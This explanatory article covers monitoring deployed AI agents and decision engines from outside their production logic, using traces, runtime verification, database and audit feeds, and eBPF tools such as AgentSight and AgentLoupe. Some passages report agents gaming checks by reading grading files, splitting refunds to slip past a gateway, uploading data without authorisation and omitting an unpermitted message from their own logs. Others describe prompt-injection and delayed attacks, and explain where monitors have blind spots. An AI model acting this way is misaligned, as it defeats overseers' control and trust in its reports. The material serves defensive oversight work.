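# Monitoring deployed AI decision systems from outside their production logic

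## What is a non-intrusive governance layer?

A non-intrusive governance layer is software and accompanying procedures that check an AI system's behaviour against an organisation's rules and legal duties without altering the system's production logic. Production logic is the code, prompts, model, thresholds and workflow that determine what a deployed system decides or does. The layer works from records of what the system did and produces findings for people to act on, such as a payment that broke a rule or an unplanned rise in rejected applications. This approach suits organisations that already run a system and cannot easily rebuild it, perhaps because a vendor supplied it or because every change requires a new round of testing.

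Some of these systems are agents, in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a payment service or a customer database. Others are decision engines, which use a statistical model, fixed rules or both to turn case data into a score or decision. A hypothetical retailer might run one of each. Its refund agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds, but a person must approve any refund above $100. Its credit-scoring engine rates customers who want to pay in instalments. The agent can go wrong in a single case, by refunding $140 without approval, while the engine is more likely to go wrong slowly, over thousands of cases that each look normal on their own.

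The layer uses telemetry, which is data that a running system emits, or that someone captures from it, about what it does. For agents the most useful form is the trace, the linked record of one task. A trace is made up of spans, each recording one step with its start, end and attributes. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry. In its *Traces* documentation, every span carries the identifier of its trace and, unless it is the root span, that of its parent. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild the whole task, even when the steps ran on different machines. If a customer asks the refund agent for $140, the root span covers the whole request. Child spans cover the model's reading of the message, the order lookup, the request for approval and the payment. The payment span might hold the amount, the order number and the approver's name as attributes.

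A trace alone does not show whether the agent behaved properly. In the OpenTelemetry format, a span's default status is "Unset", which means that the step finished without an error. A $140 refund that nobody approved also finishes without an error, so detecting the violation requires comparing the record with the retailer's rule.

Every method of observing a system affects it to some extent. Writing logs uses processor time and disk space, a tracing library runs inside the program it traces, and a network relay adds delay. "Non-intrusive" is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone who calls a layer non-intrusive has to show what it affects and how much. Both depend largely on the observation point, the place where the layer captures telemetry.

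### Inside or outside, observing or holding

Where a control sits is a separate question from whether it can stop an action, though people often confuse the two. An embedded control is part of the system's own code, workflow, prompt or model, while an external one runs separately. Either kind can be a passive monitor, which checks copies of events while the action proceeds, or a blocking check, which holds the action until it returns a verdict. The retailer could therefore apply its $100 rule in any of four ways.

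| | Only observes | Holds the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the system** | The agent's own code logs every refund above $100 for a weekly review | The refund function in the agent's code refuses amounts above $100 without an approval number |
| **Outside the system** | A separate program reads copies of the traces and flags refunds above $100 that lack an approval | A gateway between the agent and the payment service keeps each refund request until a check clears it |

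Gateways cause most of the confusion about what counts as non-intrusive. A gateway is a relay that calls to models or tools pass through, and it can record those calls or hold them. The retailer may be able to install a blocking gateway without changing the agent's code, but every refund then has to wait for a decision, and some are blocked. The agent may also respond to a refusal by trying something else, such as two refunds of $70. The retailer has to choose beforehand whether refunds go through unchecked (fail-open) or stop (fail-closed) if the gateway crashes. A blocking gateway is therefore external but not passive, and a team that calls it non-intrusive because the code is unchanged is overlooking its effects on the timing and outcomes of refunds.

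Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, builds this distinction into AgenticRV, a Python framework that connects monitors to agents. An observation event reports activity and lets it continue. A decision event comes before a controlled operation and holds that operation while the monitors reach their verdicts. Ferrando warns that the timing of an event doesn't reliably show which kind it is, because an event labelled "before" is still passive if the connector that emitted it can only observe. His connector for the Model Context Protocol, a standard by which agents reach outside tools, can be configured to run in either mode, so an architecture diagram may look the same in both cases. A verdict that arrives after an operation has gone ahead can't prevent it but can lead to an alert or a repair, as when the retailer's passive program prompts someone to try to recover the $140.

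The term "governance layer" can refer to systems that intervene as well as those that only observe. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which is about agents that act in the physical world, uses "runtime governance layer" for a component that decides whether an agent's intended action may be executed. The framework in *MI9* (2025) is largely external because it attaches to existing agent infrastructure through adapters, but one of its sample policies prohibits certain agents from running shell commands without approval. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) uses telemetry as the signal for interventions that gradually escalate. A buyer can therefore learn very little from the term alone about whether a product will ever stop an action.

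The argument for placing governance outside the production logic is largely about accountability. *Invisible Governance Is Not Enough*, a contributor's post on a European Commission forum, objects that when rules sit deep inside a platform, outsiders cannot find out who set the limits, who approved them or how to contest them. It closes by asking how external layers could remain non-intrusive and still be fully auditable. The post offers no design or evidence, so it is best read as a statement of what these layers are meant to achieve. There is also a case for embedded controls, especially where an action is hard to undo.

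### Where the idea comes from

The tracing technology grew out of performance monitoring. A large internet service may consist of many modules, written by different teams in different languages and running on thousands of machines, so it is hard to tell which module is making a request slow. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010) described Google's tracing system in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*. They aimed for low overhead, deployment everywhere, and "application-level transparency", which means that tracing should work without any effort from the programmers of individual services. In a passage quoted in the summary *Dapper, A Large Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, they warned that tracing becomes fragile when it relies on those programmers, because their bugs and omissions often break it. A governance layer uses the same method and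 faces the same risk, but it needs different information from the records. Engineers use traces to find where a slow request spent its time, while a compliance officer needs to know whether anyone had permission. The schema in *MI9* therefore extends ordinary tracing with events that standard infrastructure telemetry leaves out, such as an agent's revision of its own objectives.

Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, supplies a stricter notion of checking. It compares one actual execution of a program with a specification, a precise statement of which executions are acceptable. It makes no attempt to prove in advance that the program will always behave. The retailer's rule, for a refund *r*, could read:

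*refund(r) and amount(r) > 100 ⇒ O approved(r)*

Here *O* means "now or at some earlier point". A monitor evaluates the formula each time a refund event arrives, and reports a violation if the left side is true and the right side is false. Runtime enforcement, the companion technique, also controls whether the operation goes ahead. Because such a formula can refer to the past, the monitor can catch violations that a filter on single messages cannot. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and treats compliance as a property of a whole stream of events. In the system it describes, an interceptor around the agent's tool calls blocks non-compliant events and writes an audit log.

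The small *r* in the formula is important. Ferrando calls an observation sufficient for a rule only if any two executions that produce the same observation also get the same answer under the rule. Where that fails, no monitor working from those records alone can be exact. He tested this with eight scripted requests to send reports, each of which required an approval for its own incident as well as an acceptable destination and content. Six of the requests were unsafe. With full records, his two monitors stopped all six and released both safe ones. When he erased the identifiers that tied events to incidents, one unsafe report got through because approvals for different incidents had become indistinguishable. When he limited the temporal monitor to the reporting tool's traffic, it had no record of the approvals, and the gate blocked both safe reports. No language model chose the actions in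 this test, so it demonstrates a mechanism but gives no error rate for agents in general. The same limit applies to the retailer, whose $100 rule cannot be checked from a trace that shows an approval but not which refund it was for.

Banks contributed the organisational side. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, traces the history in *Model Risk Management* (2026). It issued a bulletin on credit-scoring models in 1997 and, in April 2011, joint guidance with the Federal Reserve on the risk that banks run when they rely on models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted that guidance in 2017, and all three agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model still performs as expected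 when products, clients or market conditions change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with actual results, such as predicted defaults with real ones. The agencies also want "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who have enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get something changed. Software can't supply effective challenge, because a layer can flag the same fault every week to a team that has no authority over the model's owners.

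The banking tradition fits the retailer's credit engine much better than its refund agent, although the retailer is not a bank and the agencies describe the guidance as unenforceable even for banks. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. That definition would cover a statistical credit score but not an engine made only of fixed rules. The agencies also put generative and agentic AI out of scope as "novel and rapidly evolving". On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess those technologies, without creating new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) highlights the framework's example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which might pose more risk than a sophisticated model that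 only helps staff with drafting. By that reasoning, the retailer's refund agent deserves attention because it can move money, regardless of how good its language model is.

### Why testing before release is not enough

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), gives several reasons why a retailer should keep monitoring both systems even after testing them thoroughly. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. An agent may respond differently to the same instruction, so passing a test does not guarantee how it will behave on the next run. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. For the credit engine, the more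 ordinary danger is drift, a change after release in the system's inputs, its outputs, or the relation between inputs and true outcomes. Drift can occur even if the engine itself stays the same, for example because the retailer's customers change.

Rao and colleagues define the post-deployment period as the time after a system enters "at least partial working operation". They define monitoring as any measurement, potentially continuous, of the system and the components that interact with it directly. This includes field studies, user surveys, and measurement from inside or outside the system, so a governance layer is one way of doing part of this monitoring.

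They divide the job into six categories:

- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operational: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality?
- Security: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it adhere to the relevant laws, standards and directives?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

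A layer that reads traces is well suited to answering the operational question and much of the compliance one, but not the others. A trace can show that a manager approved a refund four seconds after the request arrived, but not whether she read it, and the credit engine's records can't show whether instalment credit left customers better off. Operational and compliance monitoring made up a smaller share of the material that Rao and colleagues collected, so the area where such a layer is most useful is among the less discussed. The compliance difficulties that people raised were more about what to monitor than how to monitor it.

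The material came from three virtual workshops in April and May 2025 and a literature review. One workshop brought together 33 specialists from federal agencies, another 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest, held with the NIST AI Consortium, had 157 attendees. Rao and colleagues give the number of outside experts as about 200. Their appendix also gives a total of over 250 participants, but the three attendance figures add up to 216. Staff took notes but made no recordings, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The literature review began with 23 papers and grew to 87, with a cut-off in June 2025. The result is an orderly account of what practitioners found difficult, but it predates most of the agents of 2026 and does not measure how often monitoring catches a fault.

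Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". Workshop participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against, and some were unsure what to do after finding an anomaly. One asked how monitoring differs from an audit, which their report lists as an open question. Logs are scattered across distributed infrastructure, so a complete trace is hard to assemble. Reliable labels for judging a system's outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. Labels for the retailer's credit engine are always late, because nobody knows whether a customer was a good risk until she has repaid the instalments or stopped paying them.

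## How does the layer collect data from systems already in use?

The retailer's refund agent leaves records in several places. Its server writes log files, the order and payment systems update databases, and the model's provider keeps a record of each call. Requests also travel between these systems over a network. A governance layer can collect data at any of these points. Each one requires a different change to the installation and misses different information, so the retailer will probably need more than one.

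### Observation points above the operating system

The records that a system already writes are usually the easiest to collect. A log exporter is a small program that reads log files as they grow and forwards the new lines. OpenTelemetry's version, the File Log receiver, can save a checkpoint each time it polls the files, which lets it restart without losing or duplicating entries (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The retailer has to install the exporter and let it read the files, but doesn't have to change the agent. The exporter can forward only what the programmers chose to log, so if the agent logs "refund issued" without an amount, the exporter can't forward the amount. Some services also leave the trace identifier out of their logs, so someone who finds a failed request in a trace has no sure way to find the matching log lines, a problem that OpenTelemetry (2026) raised in October.

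Databases offer a second kind of existing record. Most keep a transaction log of committed changes so that they can recover from a crash. A technique called change data capture follows that log and turns each change into an event. When the payment system adds a row to its refunds table, the event contains the row's data, such as the amount and order number. A database administrator must usually change a setting and create an account with the necessary rights. The events show effects but not attempts or reasons. An order lookup produces no event because it changes nothing, and neither does a refund that the database rolled back. The retailer could instead query the table every few minutes. That needs only read access, but if a value changes twice between queries, the intermediate value is missed. For the credit engine, a database may be the best single source if each row keeps the applicant's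 data and the score as well as the final decision.

If the agent runs on a vendor's platform, the retailer can't install anything on the machine, so the layer relies on an audit feed, which is a stream or file of events that the vendor provides to customers. An administrator switches the feed on and gives the layer a credential to read it. The feed may show who changed an agent's settings, when the agent ran and which data it opened, but the vendor decides what to include. Some commercial products combine these feeds. Help Net Security's *Trust3 AI's AgentDOS monitors AI agent activity, data access, and token consumption* describes one that gathers logs and traces from platforms such as Databricks Agent Bricks and Microsoft Copilot Studio. No such product can replay a prompt or tool call that the platform never exported, although this one is advertised as tracing every decision "with full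 fidelity".

Library instrumentation produces much richer records of an agent that the retailer runs itself. When the agent starts, a monitoring library replaces certain functions, such as the one that calls the model, with wrappers. Each wrapper starts a span, calls the original function, copies selected details of the request and response, and closes the span. *Telemetry that matters* (2026), from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts OpenTelemetry, describes "zero-code" forms of this technique that leave the source code unchanged. It recommends them for fast initial rollouts and for third-party software that a team can't edit.

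Zero-code instrumentation still affects the agent. The library shares the agent's memory and could crash it, so a careful team would test the two together before release. The library also misses any function it doesn't wrap, such as a refund tool that the retailer's programmers wrote. A later version of the agent framework may move or rename a function, and OpenTelemetry (2026) lists keeping up with framework changes as part of the work of instrumentation. Some frameworks now produce their own spans. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, warns that adding a wrapper to such a framework can create duplicate spans, and a monitor that doesn't check for duplicates would count one refund as two.

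A gateway captures content without running inside the agent. The retailer changes the address where the agent sends its model calls, often through a configuration setting, and the gateway relays the calls to the provider. A service mesh can do something similar without a change to the agent's settings, because the hosting platform runs a small proxy beside each service and routes traffic through it. If the gateway decrypts the calls, it can record complete prompts and answers, including the model's requests to use tools. A proxy that relays encrypted traffic without decrypting it records little more than destination, timing and size.

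A gateway in front of the model doesn't record the refund itself, because the agent calls the payment service separately. The agent usually includes the result in its next call to the model, but the gateway then records only the agent's copy of the result. The gateway also misses model calls that bypass it, such as those from a developer's script that uses its own key. Every call that goes through the gateway depends on the gateway working, even if it only records calls.

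The retailer can avoid that dependence by copying traffic to a separate recorder. A network device can copy packets, or a proxy can copy whole requests. Either method requires a change to network or proxy settings but none to the agent. Copied packets remain encrypted unless the recorder has the keys. A proxy can copy requests after decrypting them, but many proxies don't copy the original responses, so the recorder may show that the agent requested a refund but not whether the payment service approved it. Copies can also get lost under heavy load. The recorder must not be a working copy of the payment service, or the retailer could pay each refund twice.

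| Observation point | What the retailer must change | What the records show | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing logs | Install an exporter and grant read access | Whatever the programmers chose to log | Unlogged details, often including the trace identifier |
| Database changes | Database settings and an account | Committed refunds, scores and decisions | Lookups, failed attempts and reasons |
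| Platform audit feed | A platform setting and a credential | Agent runs, settings changes and data access, as the vendor allows | Anything the vendor leaves out |
| Instrumentation library | Add a library and restart the agent | Model calls and tool calls, step by step | Functions that the library doesn't wrap |
| Gateway or mesh proxy | The address for calls, or the network route | Full prompts and answers, if the proxy decrypts them | Tools that run elsewhere and calls that bypass the proxy |
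| Copied traffic | Network or proxy settings | Requests, and sometimes responses | Encrypted content, lost copies and work inside the agent |

Teams can also capture activity through the operating system's kernel, which avoids several of these changes but makes the records harder to interpret.

### How OpenTelemetry carries the records

OpenTelemetry's common formats come with a common way to send the data. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) marked the project's move to the foundation's highest level of maturity on May 21, 2026. A span passes through four steps:

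1. The instrumented program starts a span and creates its identifier, along with a new trace identifier if the span is the root.
2. When the program calls another service, it puts the trace identifier and its current span's identifier in a header of the request. The other service reads the header and starts its own span as a child.
3. When the step finishes, the program adds the end time and status. It then exports the span in OTLP, the OpenTelemetry Protocol, which OpenObserve describes as a binary format for moving telemetry from the program to a collector and onwards.
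4. The Collector, a separate program, receives the span. It can rename fields, delete sensitive values, and forward copies to more than one destination.

The Collector can make a governance layer easy to add. If the retailer's engineers already trace the refund agent to find slow requests, the retailer can configure the Collector to send a second copy of the spans to the layer without changing the agent. The retailer would first have to check whether the engineers keep only a sample of the traces, as many do to save money.

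The header works only when one program calls another over a network. It doesn't cover programs that start other programs directly, as in OpenTelemetry's example of a workflow runner that starts a shell, which starts a build tool, which starts test processes. An agent that runs shell commands creates the same kind of chain, so its trace may stop at the first command. In September, OpenTelemetry asked for help stabilising a method that passes the identifiers through environment variables instead of the header.

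#### The conventions for generative AI

Two programs can share this format and still use different names for the same thing, so OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for spans and attributes. The conventions for generative AI are much less settled than the project as a whole. The June issue of Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that version 1.42.0 of the general conventions had moved them to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that they were still labelled "Development" there and that the new repository had no official release by August 21. A company that builds rules on these names has to expect some of them to change.

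OpenTelemetry has already renamed some of its attributes. Its attribute list, *Gen AI*, marks `gen_ai.system` as deprecated in favour of `gen_ai.provider.name`, and `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` in favour of `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. Under the transition rules, libraries that already used version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep sending the old names unless the user sets an environment variable. Two agents in the same company can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but record the same data under different names.

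The `gen_ai.operation.name` attribute gives the type of each operation, such as `chat` for a model call, `invoke_agent` for running an agent or `execute_tool` for using a tool. Other attributes record the provider, the requested model, the model that responded, and the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models process). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name, identifier and version, along with a conversation identifier. It also distinguishes remote agent services from agents that run inside the calling program, because only remote services involve a call to another process.

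OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warns that the recorded provider name reflects the library's best knowledge and may be wrong, because several providers accept requests in OpenAI's format. If the retailer allows customer data to go to only one approved provider, a check on `gen_ai.provider.name` alone could pass a call that a gateway had forwarded to a different company. The server address and the response model give further clues, but the gateway's routing log would be better evidence.

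Under the April 2026 text of the conventions, libraries should not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs unless the user opts in, because this content is sensitive and often large. In a sample for OpenAI's library in Greptime's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), model calls produce spans automatically, but capturing their content requires a separate setting. The conventions describe two ways to keep content. A team can put it directly on the spans, which is suggested for places such as pre-production environments, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span, which allows separate access controls. The second method may use a hook, a piece of the team's own code that runs inside the agent's process. Under the conventions, libraries should call the hook even for spans that sampling would discard.

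Tool arguments and results are also opt-in, which matters more for the retailer's $100 rule because the refund amount is an argument of the refund tool. By default, an agent that follows the conventions exactly will produce a trace that shows it issued a refund but not the amount. In Ferrando's terms, the trace is not sufficient for the rule, because a $40 refund and a $140 refund look the same. The retailer has to turn on recording of the arguments, with the privacy duties that follow, or take the amount from the payment system.

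### One refund as a trace

A customer writes to the retailer asking for a $140 refund on order 58213. The table traces this request, using invented values. Every span has the same 32-character trace identifier, `9f2c71d04be8a6353d1e80c4b75fa912`. The numbers in brackets stand for the parent spans' identifiers, and times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The table shows only the first of four model calls; the agent makes another after each tool returns its result.

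| Span (parent) | Start | Recorded by default | Recorded if switched on | The governance layer must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `POST /messages` (none) | 17:02:00.0 | `http.request.method` = POST | | **Customer's jurisdiction:** US-CA |
| 2. `invoke_agent refund-agent` (1) | 17:02:00.1 | `gen_ai.agent.version` = 2.3.0; `gen_ai.conversation.id` = conv_8841 | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | **Policy version:** refunds-14 |
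| 3. `chat model-x` (2) | 17:02:00.2 | `gen_ai.request.model` = model-x; `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` = 812 | `gen_ai.input.messages`, with the customer's text | |
| 4. `execute_tool lookup_order` (2) | 17:02:02.0 | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` = call_01 | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` = paid, $140 | |
| 5. `execute_tool request_approval` (2) | 17:02:03.9 | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` = call_02 | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` = approved | **Approval reference:** AP-3307, issued at 17:02:46.0 |
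| 6. `execute_tool issue_refund` (2) | 17:02:47.3 | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` = call_03 | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` = order 58213, $140 | **Link** between refund RF-9120 and AP-3307 |
| 7. `POST /refunds` (6) | 17:02:47.5 | `http.response.status_code` = 201 | | **Amount paid:** $140, from the payment ledger |

OpenTelemetry's list of AI attributes has no entry for a policy version, an approval or a customer's jurisdiction. The retailer could add its own attributes to the agent's spans, but that would mean changing the agent. The layer can instead look up this information afterwards. It uses the order number to find the customer's address, and the refund number to find the approval in the managers' approval application. The policy version comes from a dated list of the retailer's rules. Each lookup must return the value that applied at 17:02 that day, because the customer may have moved since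 then and the retailer may have raised its limit to $150.

The manager in this example replies within a minute. If she replied the next morning, the agent would probably issue the refund in a new trace, and the layer would have to connect the two traces through the conversation identifier. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, tells its users that every span in a conversation must carry that identifier. The April text of the conventions didn't list the identifier among the attributes of a tool span, so a library could follow the conventions and Honeycomb still wouldn't group the refund call with the rest of the conversation.

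Real libraries depart further from the table. In May 2026, Groves, an engineer at Datadog, ranked thirteen libraries and frameworks by how closely their output followed the conventions. He called it a personal list, and it gives no error rates, but it describes specific faults. OpenLIT attached tool calls to the parent span as attributes instead of creating separate `execute_tool` spans. A rule that searches for a span named `execute_tool issue_refund` would find nothing and report no violations. Spring AI used the right names but sent every value as text. A monitor that also compared amounts as text would rank "95" above "100" and set off an alarm over a harmless $95 refund.

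### Joining records from several sources

The layer has to convert records from different sources to one format before it can apply a rule to them. The trace might give a refund as "140.00" at 17:02:47 UTC, while the payment ledger stores 14000 cents at 10:02:47 Pacific time. The layer converts the amounts to one unit and the times to one time zone, and maps each source's field names to the layer's own. It then uses the refund number to match the two records. Keeping the original records alongside the converted ones lets someone check the conversion later.

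Some of this work can take place in the Collector. The May issue of Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that the Collector had gained functions for converting telemetry from generative AI into a consistent form. But conversion can also create mismatched names. Groves found that adapters for Langfuse and OpenInference replaced the standard `gen_ai` names with their own. A mismatch usually produces no error, and the affected dashboard shows zero. He advises teams to inspect the raw spans and test them with Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that compares attributes with the official list. For a governance layer, it is also worth sending a deliberate violation through a test copy of the agent to check whether the layer produces a finding.

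**Missing identifiers.** Trace identifiers are often lost when a request passes from one company's software to another's. DZone's *OpenTelemetry ending era of fragmented visibility* describes what happens when trace context doesn't pass between two services that use different monitoring agents. If the retailer's payment provider ignores the trace header, span 7 starts a separate trace or never reaches the retailer. The layer can then match records by business identifiers instead. An order number is a weak substitute because one order can have several partial refunds, and matching on amount and time fails when two customers get $140 in the same minute. The refund number works well if both companies record it.

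**Clock differences.** The $100 rule requires approval before payment, so the layer has to know which came first. Suppose that the clocks of two machines may differ by up to *Δ* seconds. Timestamps alone prove that event *A* came before event *B* only if

*t(B) − t(A) > Δ*

In the example, the approval application stamped its record at 17:02:46.0 and the payment service began at 17:02:47.5. If the two clocks may be 2 seconds apart, this 1.5-second gap is too small to show whether the refund was legitimate. The approval reference can show this if the approval application creates the number AP-3307 only when the manager approves. A payment request that contains the number must then have come after the approval.

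**Unregistered agents.** An employee may build a second refund agent and connect it to the payment service without telling anyone. None of the observation points inside the first agent will record it. He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, give a useful way to state such limits. They are concerned with telemetry that AI agents read when they diagnose faults, but their definition applies equally to telemetry about agents. They describe an instrumentation profile as

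*Ω = (P, S, B, C, Δ)*

where *P* is the set of authorised programs that send records, *S* the registered record formats, *B* the known blind spots, *C* the means of passing identifiers between systems, and *Δ* the clock uncertainty. Every claim about completeness holds only within that profile. Valid signatures can show that nobody altered the accepted records, but they reveal nothing about activity that no instrument covered.

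The retailer can look for unregistered agents by comparing data sources. For example, every automated refund in the payment ledger should have a matching agent trace. If one doesn't, either an unknown program issued the refund or the known agent stopped reporting. AgentDOS claims to discover and list agents automatically, but an inventory built from platform feeds can include only agents on platforms the customer has connected. As OpenTelemetry pointed out in November, an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. A regular test event from each registered agent helps distinguish the two.

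Some vendors won't provide detailed records, or will send them only to their own dashboards. SigNoz's *OTel-Native by Design* (2026) argues that software makers should let customers export telemetry to any compatible system, since customers will eventually ask for it for compliance or cost reasons. SigNoz has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells such a system. The retailer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when it can still require the vendor to export particular fields within a fixed time. After signing, it may have to rely on recording what it sends to the vendor and what it gets back. For a credit-scoring engine, those records would include the applicant's data and the score, but not the model version or thresholds unless the vendor includes them in its response.

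## What can be seen from the operating system?

Suppose the retailer lets its refund agent run small scripts, and the agent runs one to add up the week's returns. The agent's trace contains a single tool call with the script's name. If the script also reads the payment service's password from a file and sends it to an outside address, the trace looks the same, because nobody instrumented the script.

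The script can't do any of this without the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program has to make a system call to the kernel to access a file, open a network connection or start another program. Software that records system calls can therefore show what the script did, even if the agent's own records leave it out.

### Stated intent and actual effects

Operating system records show what happened on the machine but not why. A program that opens a customer file makes the same system call whether a manager asked for a report or an attacker planted an instruction. Application records, such as prompts, model replies and traces, show the agent's stated plan. Judging the action requires both kinds of record and a reliable link between them.

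In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) measured how much people can miss if they check only an agent's results. They ran 77 tasks three times each in an isolated environment that recorded the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it started. Among the tasks where all three runs passed their tests, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the files used to grade its work in 7%. They also describe a case OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent that had already retrieved the right data uploaded it to a public website without authorisation, only to get a web address its browser tool could cite.

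Auditors also can't tell from an agent's log alone whether the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that sends three messages, the third without permission, and logs only the first two. A rule applied only to the log can't detect the violation, because the log would look the same if the agent had never sent the third message. A record of that message from an independent gateway would reveal the violation.

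Stated reasons can be wrong even when nobody is hiding anything. In *Below the Stopwatch*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026) examined changes that coding agents had proposed to make software faster. Each change came with a reason that implied a measurable effect. For example, reading a file once instead of repeatedly should reduce the number of file reads. Kernel traces and processor counters showed the expected effect in 34 of 82 changes. One change, which supposedly loaded data only on demand, cut the running time by 12%, but the program made 3.5 times as many system calls and used 32 threads instead of 19. A claim may still be true when the expected effect is missing, because the test may not have reached the conditions in which the change matters. Sehgal and colleagues describe the proportions they report as preliminary.

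### How eBPF works

Most of the tools in this section collect system records with eBPF, which the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF Userspace API* defines as a way to extend and instrument the kernel without changing its source code or loading kernel modules. Modules are pieces of code that run inside the kernel with few safeguards. The name once stood for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", but eBPF now does much more than filter network packets. *eBPF Documentation*, the project's own introduction, describes roughly this sequence:

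1. An engineer writes a small program and chooses a hook, which is an event that will make the program run. The hook might be a system call or the start of a new process (a running program).
2. A process with administrator rights, or a specific permission for eBPF, loads the program into the kernel.
3. A component called the verifier examines every path that the program could take. It rejects programs that might never finish or might read memory outside their bounds.
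4. The kernel translates the program into machine instructions and attaches it to the hook.
5. Whenever the event occurs, the program runs and can save details in a shared data store, which an ordinary program outside the kernel reads.

Engineers can also attach an eBPF probe to a function inside an ordinary program or library. This is especially useful for observing agents, because the probe can copy the data an agent passes to the function without any change to the agent's code or prompts. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) mentions that Windows can run eBPF programs too, but the agent monitors described here use eBPF on Linux.

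The verifier checks only that a program is safe to run, not what data it collects, so a verified program can still copy passwords or customers' messages.

### AgentSight links model traffic to system events

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combined the two kinds of record in one tool. It works in four steps:

1. **Reading the model traffic.** An agent encrypts its messages to the model before they leave the machine, usually by calling functions in a standard encryption library. AgentSight attaches probes to these functions and copies each message before encryption and each reply after decryption. It then reassembles replies that arrive in fragments.
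2. **Recording system events.** Other probes record when programs start, open files or connect to the network. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and its descendants, meaning the programs it started, the programs those started, and so on.
3. **Linking the two.** AgentSight uses three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came shortly after a model reply (within a window of 100–500 milliseconds), and whether a filename, web address or command in the reply reappears in the system call.
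4. **Reviewing the result.** A second language model receives the linked events with instructions to act as a security analyst. It returns a written assessment and a confidence score while the agent continues to work.

In the retailer's case, the model's reply might include a request to run the script `returns.py`. If the agent starts a process with that name 200 milliseconds later, all three clues match. When the script opens the password file, ancestry still ties the event to the agent, but the model's reply doesn't mention that file. The reviewing model should treat this difference as suspicious. Zheng and colleagues say that the clues together "definitively establish causal relationships", which is too strong because two events can be close in time and share a filename by coincidence, especially on a server that handles many conversations at once.

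Three case studies tested AgentSight. In the first, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the model reviewing them flagged the sequence as an attack because it didn't fit the agent's stated goal. In the second, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same incorrect arguments, and the reviewing model identified the loop. The third followed six coding agents on a shared project and showed that some were blocking each other's access to files.

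The case studies show that the method can work, but not how often it misses an attack or raises a false alarm. Bühler and colleagues come closer to measuring error rates, although their tool applies fixed rules to system calls instead of using a reviewing model. Those rules detected four of five attack categories and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. If the runs were independent, that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 6%, which would mean many false alarms for a busy refund agent.

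### Tracing delayed effects

AgentSight's links fail when an effect comes much later through a separate program. Suppose the refund agent writes approved refunds to a file, and every night the server's scheduler starts a payment program that reads the file. The payment program isn't a descendant of the agent, and it starts hours after the time window has closed, so AgentSight couldn't link a payment to the conversation that led to it.

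Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, address this problem by attaching labels to files, processes and network connections. AgentLoupe also reads model traffic at the encryption library. When it recognises a new, independent prompt, it gives the part of the agent that sent it a numbered label. Probes in the kernel then pass the label on:

- A process started by a labelled process inherits the label.
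- A file takes the label of a labelled process that writes to it.
- A process that later opens or runs the file takes the file's label.
- A network connection can take a label from the sending process and pass it to the receiving one.

The refund file would keep its label until midnight, when the payment program would pick up the file, and AgentLoupe could trace the program's connection to the payment service back to the agent. But the label applies to the whole file, so if the file holds refunds from thirty conversations, the label can't show which conversation produced which line.

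Bao and colleagues tested two delayed attacks. In one, an agent set up a scheduled task that did harm after the agent finished. In the other, an agent left a harmful instruction in a project file, and a separate session followed it later. AgentLoupe traced both effects to the model interactions that caused them. Bao and colleagues say AgentSight can't make these links. This follows from AgentSight's design, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

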